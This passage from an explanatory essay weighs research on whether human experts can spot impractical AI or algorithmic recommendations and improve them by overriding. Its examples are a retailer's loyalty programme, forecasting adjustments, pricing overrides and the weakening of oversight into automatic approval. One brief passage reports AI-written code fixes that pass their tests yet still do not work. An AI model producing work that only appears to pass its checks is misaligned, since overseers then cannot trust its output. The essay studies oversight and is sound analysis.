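The researchers who carried out the projects found further faults. One AI proposal named a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information its experiment needed. In six of the 24 AI projects, and none of the human ones, researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of those plans involved recruiting native speakers and cultural experts, which was a major reason reviewers had found it exciting. But leaving out the six projects hardly changes the results, so these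 replacements explain little of the fall in scores.

Anyone could have looked up the dataset and found it missing, but the person who had to use it was bound to notice. Similarly, a shop manager who will have to train the cashiers may read a proposal for a loyalty program more carefully than the director who signs it.

### From prompts to loyalty programmes

Business plans may be easier to judge than these research ideas. Research is supposed to be new, whereas many retailers have already run loyalty programmes, and someone who has worked on three of them has seen how cashiers behave. The reviewers had no such inside knowledge. But business plans may also be harder to judge because, unlike a prompt, a loyalty programme can fail if busy cashiers don't use it or rivals cut their prices in response.

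Success in the study also differed from success in business. A research idea scored badly for effectiveness if it did no better than existing methods, but a loyalty programme that does no better than the present arrangement also wastes the money spent on it. Si and colleagues chose ideas that a researcher could finish within three months, which probably removed many of the least practical ones. They caution that their findings may not extend beyond research on prompting.

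Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a current one may propose ideas that hold up better when carried out. But *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), which tests models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, describes AI agents that still spend much of their time and computing power on ideas that do not improve the result. The model's age does not explain the weak correlation for human ideas either.

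### Inconsistent ratings and missed clues

Experts might fail to predict results because their ratings are inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate two sets of seven ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each set contained six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea from the researcher's own field. The human-written idea was the same in both sets, but nobody had told the participants to expect a repeat.

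Overall scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual researchers' scores were much less consistent than that average suggests. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, reliability was 0.59 for their overall scores and 0.52 for their scores on how easily someone could implement the idea. Zhang, Wang and Chen calculate that one person's score must change by about 4.4 points before it clearly reflects a change of mind. If the retailer's marketing manager gives a plan 4 out of 10 in March and 7 in April, the difference may have nothing to do with the plan. Such inconsistency also weakens experiments that treat experts' opinions as the right answer, such as the one with MIT Solve.

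But inconsistency of this size would weaken a strong correlation between ratings and results without hiding it. If experts' ratings before and after the work measured the same underlying quality, each with a reliability of 0.59, they would still correlate at about 0.59. Si and colleagues found far lower correlations, though they used different reviewers at each stage, which adds disagreement between people.

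Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts a simpler question, which of two research ideas had worked better in published tests. They recruited 25 researchers and had five judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was correct for 48.9% of pairs, about the same as chance. Even the best performer on each topic, identified with hindsight, averaged only 60%. Mathematically complex ideas often misled the experts.

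The experts were guessing more than they were following a shared, mistaken theory. Each agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. So if the retailer asks five managers about a plan and four like it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

However, Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results. The trained model chose correctly for 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a full set of 1,585, while the untrained model did no better than chance. The descriptions evidently contained clues to what would work. The experts had read many papers, but had probably never made thousands of predictions and checked each against the outcome.

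### The record on plans that people write

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky described the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when their earlier projects overran. They traced it to what they called an internal approach, in which planners think through the steps of the project in front of them. Each possible setback looks unlikely, so the planners expect none. Suppose the loyalty programme depends on ten independent things, such as the software arriving on time and the cashiers remembering to ask, and each has a 95% chance of going well. The chance that all ten go well is only about 60%.

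In an external approach, the reviewer looks at how similar projects turned out, and can then doubt a plan without guessing which setback will occur or naming the plan's fault. The record of similar projects also limits how much weight an impression deserves. Suppose comparable programmes earned 10,000 dollars a year on average, and the proposed one looks as good as those that earned 60,000. If the correlation between first impressions and results is 0.2, the best forecast is 10,000 + 0.2 × 50,000, or 20,000 dollars a year.

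Kahneman and Tversky warn that knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, can keep people from seeing that similar cases are relevant. This complicates the argument for local knowledge. The buyer who remembers the till contract may be well placed to catch that problem but still be poor at predicting whether customers will join.

People are similarly optimistic about ordinary tasks. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) surveyed psychology students who were finishing a thesis. The students expected to need 33.9 more days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. But students who predicted later finishes usually did finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so adding three weeks to each forecast would have removed most of the average error. Si and colleagues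 found the opposite pattern for human research ideas. Reviewers' forecasts were right on average but almost useless for identifying which ideas would succeed, a problem that no fixed allowance can correct.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared estimates with results for 2,062 large public projects in 104 countries. After adjusting for inflation, average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Rail projects cost 40% more than planned and attracted 34% fewer passengers, although forecasts of road and bridge use were fairly accurate on average. The estimates did not improve over the 86 years of data. If the 120,000-dollar loyalty programme overran by as much as the average rail project, it would cost 168,000 dollars and exceed the budget it had appeared to fit.

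Bad forecasting may not be the whole explanation. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that governments tend to build the projects that look best on paper, which are disproportionately those whose cost estimates happened to be too low. Even honest estimates would then lead to overruns. The retailer has the same problem if its AI system drafts thirty plans and recommends the one with the highest projected profit. Flyvbjerg and Bester also think that badly run projects are less likely to release their figures, which would make the true record worse than the one they report.

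A plan can also stay within budget and still fail. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that half of the projects studied by Alexander Budzier, a project researcher at Oxford, came in on or under budget. Only 8% met both budget and schedule, and about 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits. Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. It went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it did not fit the business. A reviewer who checked only cost and schedule would have had no reason to object.

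Budzier also found that the strongest warning sign of a large cost overrun was people on the project calling it unique. Managers who insist that their company is different may be right about a contract, but this belief also discourages them from looking at what happened elsewhere.

### Whether AI-written plans are harder to judge

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by nearly two points but did not overrate human ideas, so AI ideas were harder to judge in that respect. But the reviewers were about equally bad at predicting which ideas in each group would turn out best. Overoptimistic plans are also not unique to AI, since planners underestimated the cost of dams and railways long before language models existed.

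Polish may explain the extra two points. In an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, Kahneman said that people who can construct a simple, coherent story feel confident in it however well grounded it is. Language models produce coherent stories easily. But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Customers were more willing to buy products based on AI ideas than on human ones, but their willingness hardly changed when an AI system rewrote the human ideas in its own style. The customers were not expert reviewers, and nobody made the products, so the experiment cannot show whether experts would resist a polished but unworkable plan.

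Another possible explanation for the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is that human authors discard unworkable ideas before anyone else sees them. Si and colleagues noticed that people were better than the AI agent at keeping experiments small enough to finish in three months. A researcher who has tried to recruit native speakers knows how hard it is and may never propose it. Reviewers could come to rely on this filtering without realising it, and then wrongly assume that an AI proposal reflects the same practical experience. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the problem should shrink as developers train models on the results of plans as well as the plans themselves.

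Reviewers of AI plans have the advantage of not having written them. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task. The observers overestimated the time and made more use of the person's past record. A manager who reviews an AI system's proposal may therefore avoid the planning fallacy, but perhaps reject workable plans as a result. The advantage probably fades if the manager commissioned the proposal or has already promised the board a spring launch.

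### Where experience can be trusted

Experienced intensive care nurses can sometimes tell that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired such skill, and Kahneman, who was known for studying people's errors, spent several years working out when to trust professionals' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the situation must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and that the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also tie expertise to predictable tasks with immediate, accurate feedback.

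Some of the retailer's decisions probably meet both conditions. A shop manager who sets Saturday staffing makes about fifty such decisions a year and sees the queues the same day. Ordering fresh food is similar, because empty shelves and waste show up within days. If an AI system recommends three cashiers for the Saturday before Christmas, the manager's sense that this cannot work deserves considerable weight.

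Experts need more than repetition to develop good judgment. Loan officers decide many cases, but few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend leaving personal loans to algorithms, which apply weak signs consistently. Meehl's formulas did better than clinicians in this kind of case.

A new loyalty programme offers managers neither reliable cues nor much chance to learn from experience. A manager may launch one or two in a career, and the results take a year or more to arrive and can be hard to separate from the effects of other changes, such as a price war or new tills. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that entering a market, buying a company and investing in research do not offer highly reliable cues either, but he thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then test them. Kahneman was warier, especially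 when a problem is close to unique. They disagree mainly about how much to trust intuition when the evidence is thin.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who was about to develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A director who gives favoured plans the best staff and the largest budget may similarly credit their own judgement when those plans succeed.

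Experts could still be useful if they knew which plans they could not judge. Kahneman and Klein are doubtful, because people feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is flimsy. But scientists did much better at this than the theory might suggest in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

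This is encouraging for expert review, because a manager who can say "nobody can tell from this document" gives the director a reason to try the programme in two shops first. However, cases that nobody can judge from the document may be common. The scientists' accuracy could average 20% only if no more than about a fifth of their answers were in the 80% group. They were also answering questions in fields with stable physical laws, and had no colleagues or bosses to impress.

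Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. The retailer's shop manager has watched cashiers work through long queues hundreds of times and can probably say whether they will ask customers to sign up, but has much less basis for predicting how many members would have paid full price anyway. If the director asks only whether the programme will work, the manager's answer will combine a sound judgement with a guess, and the manager may feel equally sure of both.

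## Whether experts improve recommendations when they override them

A company can measure the value of its experts' objections by acting on them in some shops, ignoring them in others and comparing the profits. Some retailers have done this, and other companies have at least kept records of recommendations, changes and results. Most of their systems are forecasting or optimisation software, not language models, and recommend quantities or prices instead of strategies. Their records are therefore better evidence of whether overrides help in general than of whether experts catch plans that cannot work.

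### Merchants who kept the slow sellers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American car parts retailer. The company had built a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal to free up shelf space. Its buyers, or merchants, could overrule the tool and keep a product. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that they did so 71% of the time.

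For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The stores where it followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. The tool had almost no sales history for these products, but the merchants told the researchers that they talked all the time to manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers see early which parts are selling because they supply the dealerships where owners get parts while their cars are under warranty. The overall result of the overrides was negative because the vast majority of the products were older.

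This supports the view that experts help when they know something the system doesn't. But the merchants also overruled the tool on older parts, where they had no such advantage. Each override left things unchanged, as when the retailer's marketing manager rejects a loyalty programme.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profits were 4.92% higher than with no human intervention.

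Whether a product was new again made a large difference. On the researchers' scale, the merchants cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones. About 97% of the net profit gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before, and in three of the lower-earning tenths the merchants' changes reduced profits. A company with limited expert time could therefore have skipped most of the reviews and lost very little profit.

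The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results diverge, but one plausible reason is that the merchants faced an easier question in the second. Someone who corrects a forecast only has to judge how many units will sell. Someone who vetoes a removal also has to judge whether another product would make better use of the shelf. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* found, in a laboratory experiment and a field study, that forecasts were more accurate when planners' judgement helped to train the model than when planners adjusted its finished forecasts. By analogy, the retailer's buyer might do better to tell the AI system about the till contract and ask for a new plan than to repair the old one by hand.

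### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow a small part of the market such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further. They know about trends the algorithm can't detect, but they apply the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more.

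Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments on these overrides. They ranked the managers' proposed discounts by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. For 15 days, they blocked a random selection of proposals from the worse half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is probably so large because there was little profit to start with. With the discounts in place, one half of these items made money on average and the other half lost money.

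The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days. Among the items that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and overall profit did not change significantly. Profit fell when the blocked overrides were in the half that the software ranked as better, and seemed to rise when they were in the worse half, although that increase could be due to chance.

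A company that looked only at the average might conclude that its managers' overrides did not affect profit, even though some were valuable and others were probably harmful. Software could tell them apart, which is surprising because a forecast based on the company's data should not be able to identify good overrides if they relied entirely on facts missing from that data. Huelden and colleagues suggest this may be because the pricing algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week, that managers can exceed. Some good overrides may therefore have helped by making price changes that the limits prevented, rather than by using information the algorithm lacked.

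Two weeks is a short time to judge discounts, since shops often use them to clear stock before a season ends. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando. The ranking needs a forecast of profit with and without the override, which the retailer could produce when pricing a coat but not when launching its first loyalty programme.

Overrides can also look good because the recommendations they replace are poor. Columbia Business School describes a company that gave its sales force discretion over local prices. An analysis estimated that central prices, optimised for each market with information the company already had, could have earned up to 27% more than the sales force's prices. Nobody tried those central prices, but the estimate suggests that improving the software may be worth more than letting people correct it.

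### How real knowledge can make a decision worse

Suppose the retailer's AI system recommends how many cases of bottled water each shop should order. The true need differs from the recommendation by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 cases. If the shops follow every recommendation, their mean squared error, the average squared difference between order and need, is 10², or 100.

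The shop manager can estimate the difference, but with an error that has a standard deviation of 15 cases. The estimate is still informative, since it correlates with the true difference at about 0.55. But if the manager adjusts the order by the full estimate, the manager's error replaces the recommendation's error, and the mean squared error rises to 15², or 225.

The manager would do better to make only part of the change. If *w* is the weight the manager gives to what they sense, the mean squared error is 100(1 − *w*)² + 225*w*².

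| Weight on the manager's sense | Change to the order when the manager senses a need for 20 more cases | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.31 | 6 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 81 |
| 0.62 | 12 | about 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 225 |

The best weight to give the manager's adjustment is 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31, and any weight below about 0.62 is better than ignoring the manager. So a manager who feels sure that the shop needs 20 more cases should order six more. Few people would find that natural. A manager who orders all 20 will do worse than one who knows nothing and follows the system.

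Kesavan and colleagues use a similar model to explain their merchants' results. Every change adds its own variance to the forecast error, but it also removes some if the merchant tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. If ε is the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change, the variance of the error changes by var(η) + 2cov(ε, η), so the change helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In the water example, a full adjustment adds 325 and removes 200, which is why the error rises from 100 to 225. The merchants' changes added about 2,361 and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,769. By the same arithmetic, their changes were only about an eighth too large on average.

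The right weight depends on how good the manager's information is. If a marathon will pass the shop on Sunday and the manager knows roughly how many runners to expect, the standard deviation of the manager's error might fall from 15 cases to 2, and the best weight would rise to 0.96. The till contract, like Meehl's broken leg, is an extreme case because the buyer can be almost certain about it. A good reviewer should therefore change some recommendations a lot and most very little.

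Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend not to adjust how much they rely on an algorithm to the value of their own information. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had useful information that it lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight each time, so they relied on the algorithm too much when their information was valuable and too little when it was not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

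The water example gives a similar figure. If the manager's information is as good as it was for the marathon half the time, and only a vague sense otherwise, the best single weight is 0.47, which gives an average squared error of about 53. Adjusting the weight to suit the information would reduce this to about 37, so the best constant weight produces 46% more error. A manager who used that constant weight would defer too much on the day of the marathon and interfere too much on an ordinary Sunday. This helps reconcile two of the views about expert review, since the same reviewer can be too deferential in some cases and too quick to object in others.

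Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling participants which information the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. Discouraging them from averaging, and having them adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, reduced it by 34%. At the retailer, the second remedy would mean asking the shop manager what information the system lacks and how many cases to add or subtract because of it, rather than how many cases the shop needs.

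People may also think their information is better than it is. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, and that overconfidence in their own information explained this better than distrust of the AI. If the shop manager believed the standard deviation of their error was 5 cases when it was 15, they would choose a weight of 0.8, and the mean squared error would be 148.

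Experts who override a recommendation also risk counting the same fact twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who combine private information with AI advice imperfectly, for example through correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent. Suppose an AI system's recommended order already includes extra water for a heatwave. A manager who adds 20 cases because of the same heatwave is using a true and relevant fact, but counting it twice.

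### Large changes and small ones

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied demand planners who adjusted computer forecasts at four supply-chain companies. They compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual demand and found that the adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate.

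According to an earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), staff from the companies' marketing, sales, production and other departments made these changes in meetings where they looked at the software's forecasts alongside promotional plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. A food manufacturer adjusted 92% of its forecasts, and manufacturers of medicines and household products adjusted just over 60%. A retailer, which had many more forecasts to make, adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

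The food manufacturer is unlikely to have had special information about 92% of its forecasts. The paper cites laboratory experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without extra information. In one, they continued even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about something specific, such as a promotion. That would explain why large changes helped more. But large changes may also be more common when the software's forecast is badly wrong and almost any correction would improve it.

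Upward adjustments were also much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. At the manufacturers, the average upward change was 57.5% of the original forecast, compared with 21.7% for downward changes. Fildes and colleagues see this as a sign of optimism.

This is mildly encouraging for the retailer, because an expert who calls a plan impractical usually wants to scale it back, for example by recruiting fewer new members or making a launch smaller. But the planners were predicting demand, not checking whether a plan could work. The data in the 2006 version come from 2003 to 2005, when the software used simple statistical methods, and better forecasts would leave planners less to correct.

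### Which experts make better overrides

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe another study of a US car-parts retailer, which examined which people make good overrides. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends which ones to stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it.

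In one product category, the managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they left a recommendation alone when they could have improved it. Out of every 100 recommendations, they therefore made roughly 10 good overrides (48 minus 38) and missed about 10 opportunities. By this estimate, they caught around half of the 20 or so recommendations that needed changing but also changed 38 of the other 80 or so, which is about as well as they would have done by tossing a coin.

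The estimate is crude. Some of the 38 may have needed a change but received one in the wrong direction. The researchers also judged overrides partly by whether they anticipated later changes in the model's own estimate of how likely a part was to sell. But these are real decisions by company managers, and they give no reason to assume that frequent overrides are a sign of good judgement.

The managers' judgement was more valuable for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, but they hardly changed their behaviour to take advantage of this. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older parts, they would override about 50% for the new ones.

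The sponsor's summary, AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), reports that generalists, such as sales managers, made better overrides than specialists who mainly planned inventory. The quality of the overrides depended on whether analysts could get local information from people outside the company, including the independent owners of some stores, and not on tenure, seniority or competence. An inventory specialist probably knows much of what is already in the model's data, while a sales manager who talks to store owners hears things that never reach the database. The retailer's junior buyer has the same kind of advantage over an outside consultant.

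But store owners also put pressure on the managers. According to FM magazine, managers said the owners worried about cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. Their decisions for independent stores were worse because they often left out parts that would probably have sold.

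Downward changes were therefore better than upward ones in the companies Fildes and colleagues studied, but here they led to mistakes. A rule that trusts every objection in favour of doing less would not work in both cases. It may be more useful to ask who benefits from the objection. When the retailer's shop managers say that cashiers won't have time to offer the loyalty programme, they may be reporting a fact that the AI system lacks, or they may not want the extra work. The marketing manager needs to talk to them to learn such facts, but also has to work out which reason is behind the objection.

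Managers can also override a recommendation by changing when they order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers repeatedly postponed orders that an algorithm recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. A company that recorded only whether managers eventually placed an order would miss both habits.

### Packing instructions that did not work

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to studying impractical recommendations. At the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells warehouse workers which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items. It is designed to fill as much of each box as possible. An arrangement that fits in the algorithm's calculations can be too fiddly for a person to pack.

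Workers departed from the algorithm's instructions on 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons. In an information deviation, the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. For example, the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, and may take a larger box.

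About three-quarters of the switches were to larger boxes, and packing time rose by 50%, according to slides from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute. If the items really didn't fit in the recommended box, workers were right to take a larger one, and the bad instruction caused the wasted time. Other workers may have taken a larger box just to save effort. The record of a switch doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a manager who saw only these figures might blame workers who were right to ignore the algorithm.

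The researchers trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box, then changed the recommendation for those orders in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%. Most of the switching continued, so the model either missed part of the problem or only partly corrected it.

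Here, the workers' overrides improved later recommendations even though nobody asked the workers to explain them. The retailer could learn the same way from decisions it makes often. If shop managers keep adding a cashier to the AI system's Saturday plan, the plan probably leaves something out. The retailer cannot learn this way about a loyalty programme, because it has only one such decision to learn from.

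### Limits that people set

Removing people altogether also has risks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention an algorithm that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and another error that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone could see that these prices are wrong without forecasting skill, and a simple price cap or floor could have prevented each error.

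*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) shows when human-set limits on an algorithm's recommendations help. It provides the theory behind the rules for petrol prices that Chen recommends. For example, if the algorithm recommends 5.10 dollars a gallon and the manager has set a cap of 5.00, the station charges 5.00.

Suppose the most profitable price is $4.90, and profit falls as the price moves away from it in either direction. A cap of $5.00 can never reduce profit, because it changes only recommendations above $5.00 and moves them closer to $4.90. But a cap of $4.70 reduces profit when the algorithm correctly recommends $4.90, because the station has to charge $4.70 instead.

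This explains Chen and colleagues' main result, that with enough data, human limits usually bring no benefit over a good algorithm. If an algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data, it will exceed a sensible cap less and less often, so the cap becomes unnecessary. A cap that is too low loses money for as long as it stays in place.

They also identify three situations in which a limit can still help. In the first, the algorithm ignores competitors, as in Chen's petrol-station example. In the second, it wrongly assumes something, for example that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A manager who remembers which past price earned the most doesn't rely on that assumption. In the third, the data contain errors. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault gave a risk-scoring tool incorrect inputs, and staff were more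 likely to override the tool's score when it was wrong. This is field evidence that people can sometimes notice a faulty recommendation, even if they often miss one.

The three results are mathematical and use linear regression, a basic statistical method, so they don't show how well limits would work with a language model. But a budget is a better limit than most because the retailer knows it has $150,000 and doesn't have to estimate that from data.

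Chen and colleagues' argument is about a single number, which makes it hard to apply to a plan with many parts. If the retailer cuts the 400,000-dollar loyalty programme to 150,000, it may pay for the software and have nothing left for the discounts. The programme would then fail even though it was within the limit.

### Advice for people who will not follow all of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study what happens when people follow only some of an algorithm's advice in a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. They show that even rare departures from the advice can produce far worse results than either following it completely or continuing as before.

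Suppose a shop has a standing bread delivery that earns it 1,000 dollars a week. The AI system recommends cancelling the delivery and ordering fresh every evening, which would earn 1,300 dollars. If the manager follows only one part of this recommendation, the shop loses 1,000 dollars. Cancelling without placing the new orders leaves the shelves empty, and placing the orders without cancelling means the shop throws away half the bread.

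If the manager follows each step with 90% probability, independently of the other, there is an 81% chance of following both, an 18% chance of following just one and a 1% chance of following neither. The expected profit is 0.81 × 1,300 − 0.18 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 883 dollars. On average, the shop would have made more money without the advice, even though the advice was correct and the manager mostly followed it.

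Now suppose the AI system had recommended two smaller improvements, each worth 50 dollars a week whether or not the manager made the other. The manager would earn only 1,100 dollars by making both, but the expected profit would be 1,090 dollars, so the less ambitious plan is better advice for this manager.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method searches for the recommendation that gives the best result when people may follow it only partly. It models what people actually do as a mixture, θ × the recommended policy + (1 − θ) × their current policy, where the adherence level θ is how closely they follow the advice. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* (2024) describes the resulting advice as safe even when people follow only part of it. One reason is that the system can always recommend what people already do, so in the model its advice need never make things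 worse.

To use the method, a company has to know its current practice and estimate how often staff will follow the advice, although Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider cases where both are uncertain. The company doesn't need to know why staff deviate. This makes the method easier to apply, but it treats a buyer who remembers the till contract the same as a manager who dislikes change. If a company chooses less ambitious plans because managers reject good ones out of habit, it will lose some of the value of the good plans.

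The method is most useful for plans that fail in execution. A loyalty programme that makes money only if cashiers mention it to every customer is fragile in the same way as the bread order. An AI system that predicted cashiers would skip this when the queue was long might recommend printing an invitation to join on every receipt. The printed invitation would probably attract fewer members than cashiers who always asked, but it would not depend on anyone remembering to ask.

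## When expert review turns into automatic approval

The car-parts merchants overruled their company's tool 71% of the time, so they were not approving its advice out of habit. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, who mostly chose the options their agent favoured, came closer to doing so. How readily skilled professionals approve advice depends a lot on their working conditions. Approval tends to become automatic when reviewers have too little time, faults are rare, the advice comes with persuasive text, or refusing causes the reviewer more trouble than approving.

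A high approval rate doesn't show that expert review has become automatic, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly every plan if nearly all of them are practical.

### Four minutes for a 20-minute check

Suppose the retailer's marketing manager needs four minutes to compare a plan's full cost with the budget, and another 16 to look through contracts and ring the colleagues the plan affects. At 20 minutes per plan, the manager can properly check 24 plans in an eight-hour day. If the AI system produces 120 plans a day for prices, orders, promotions and staffing, the manager has four minutes for each.

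The shorter check changes which faults the manager can catch, as well as how many. Suppose 12 of the 120 plans are impractical, six because they exceed a budget and six because they breach a contract. A manager who spends four minutes on every plan can catch all six budget faults, which a spreadsheet could also have found, but none of the breaches. A manager who fully checks 24 plans chosen at random, and approves the rest unread, will catch 2.4 faults on average, half of them breaches.

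People who supervise AI agents at work take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because AI-written code is hard to review, some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But other researchers have found AI-written fixes that pass their tests and still don't work. The marketing manager would take the same shortcut by treating "within budget" as proof that a plan is practical. The interviews show that such habits exist but not how common they are, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

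Reviewers can also use AI to do the checking for them. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a news report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

However, review doesn't have to collapse when output grows. A software team that doubles its output with AI might later reverse the same share of its changes as before, although that would mean twice as many reversals. Automated tests catch many software faults within minutes, and a team can usually undo a bad change quickly, but business plans lack these advantages. The retailer can't undo a loyalty programme after 50,000 customers have joined. The share of changes reversed also leaves out faults that nobody noticed or thought worth undoing, such as a working feature that nobody needed, which may stay in place for years.

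### When almost every plan is good

*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Even experts can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For their 2013 paper *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. The study is close to the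 planted-recommendation test that the retailer could run, and it suggests that a test in which faulty recommendations are common will make reviewers look better than they are in daily work.

Later work by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert separates two effects of rarity. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. Both effects could influence the retailer's manager, but only one is clearly a mistake.

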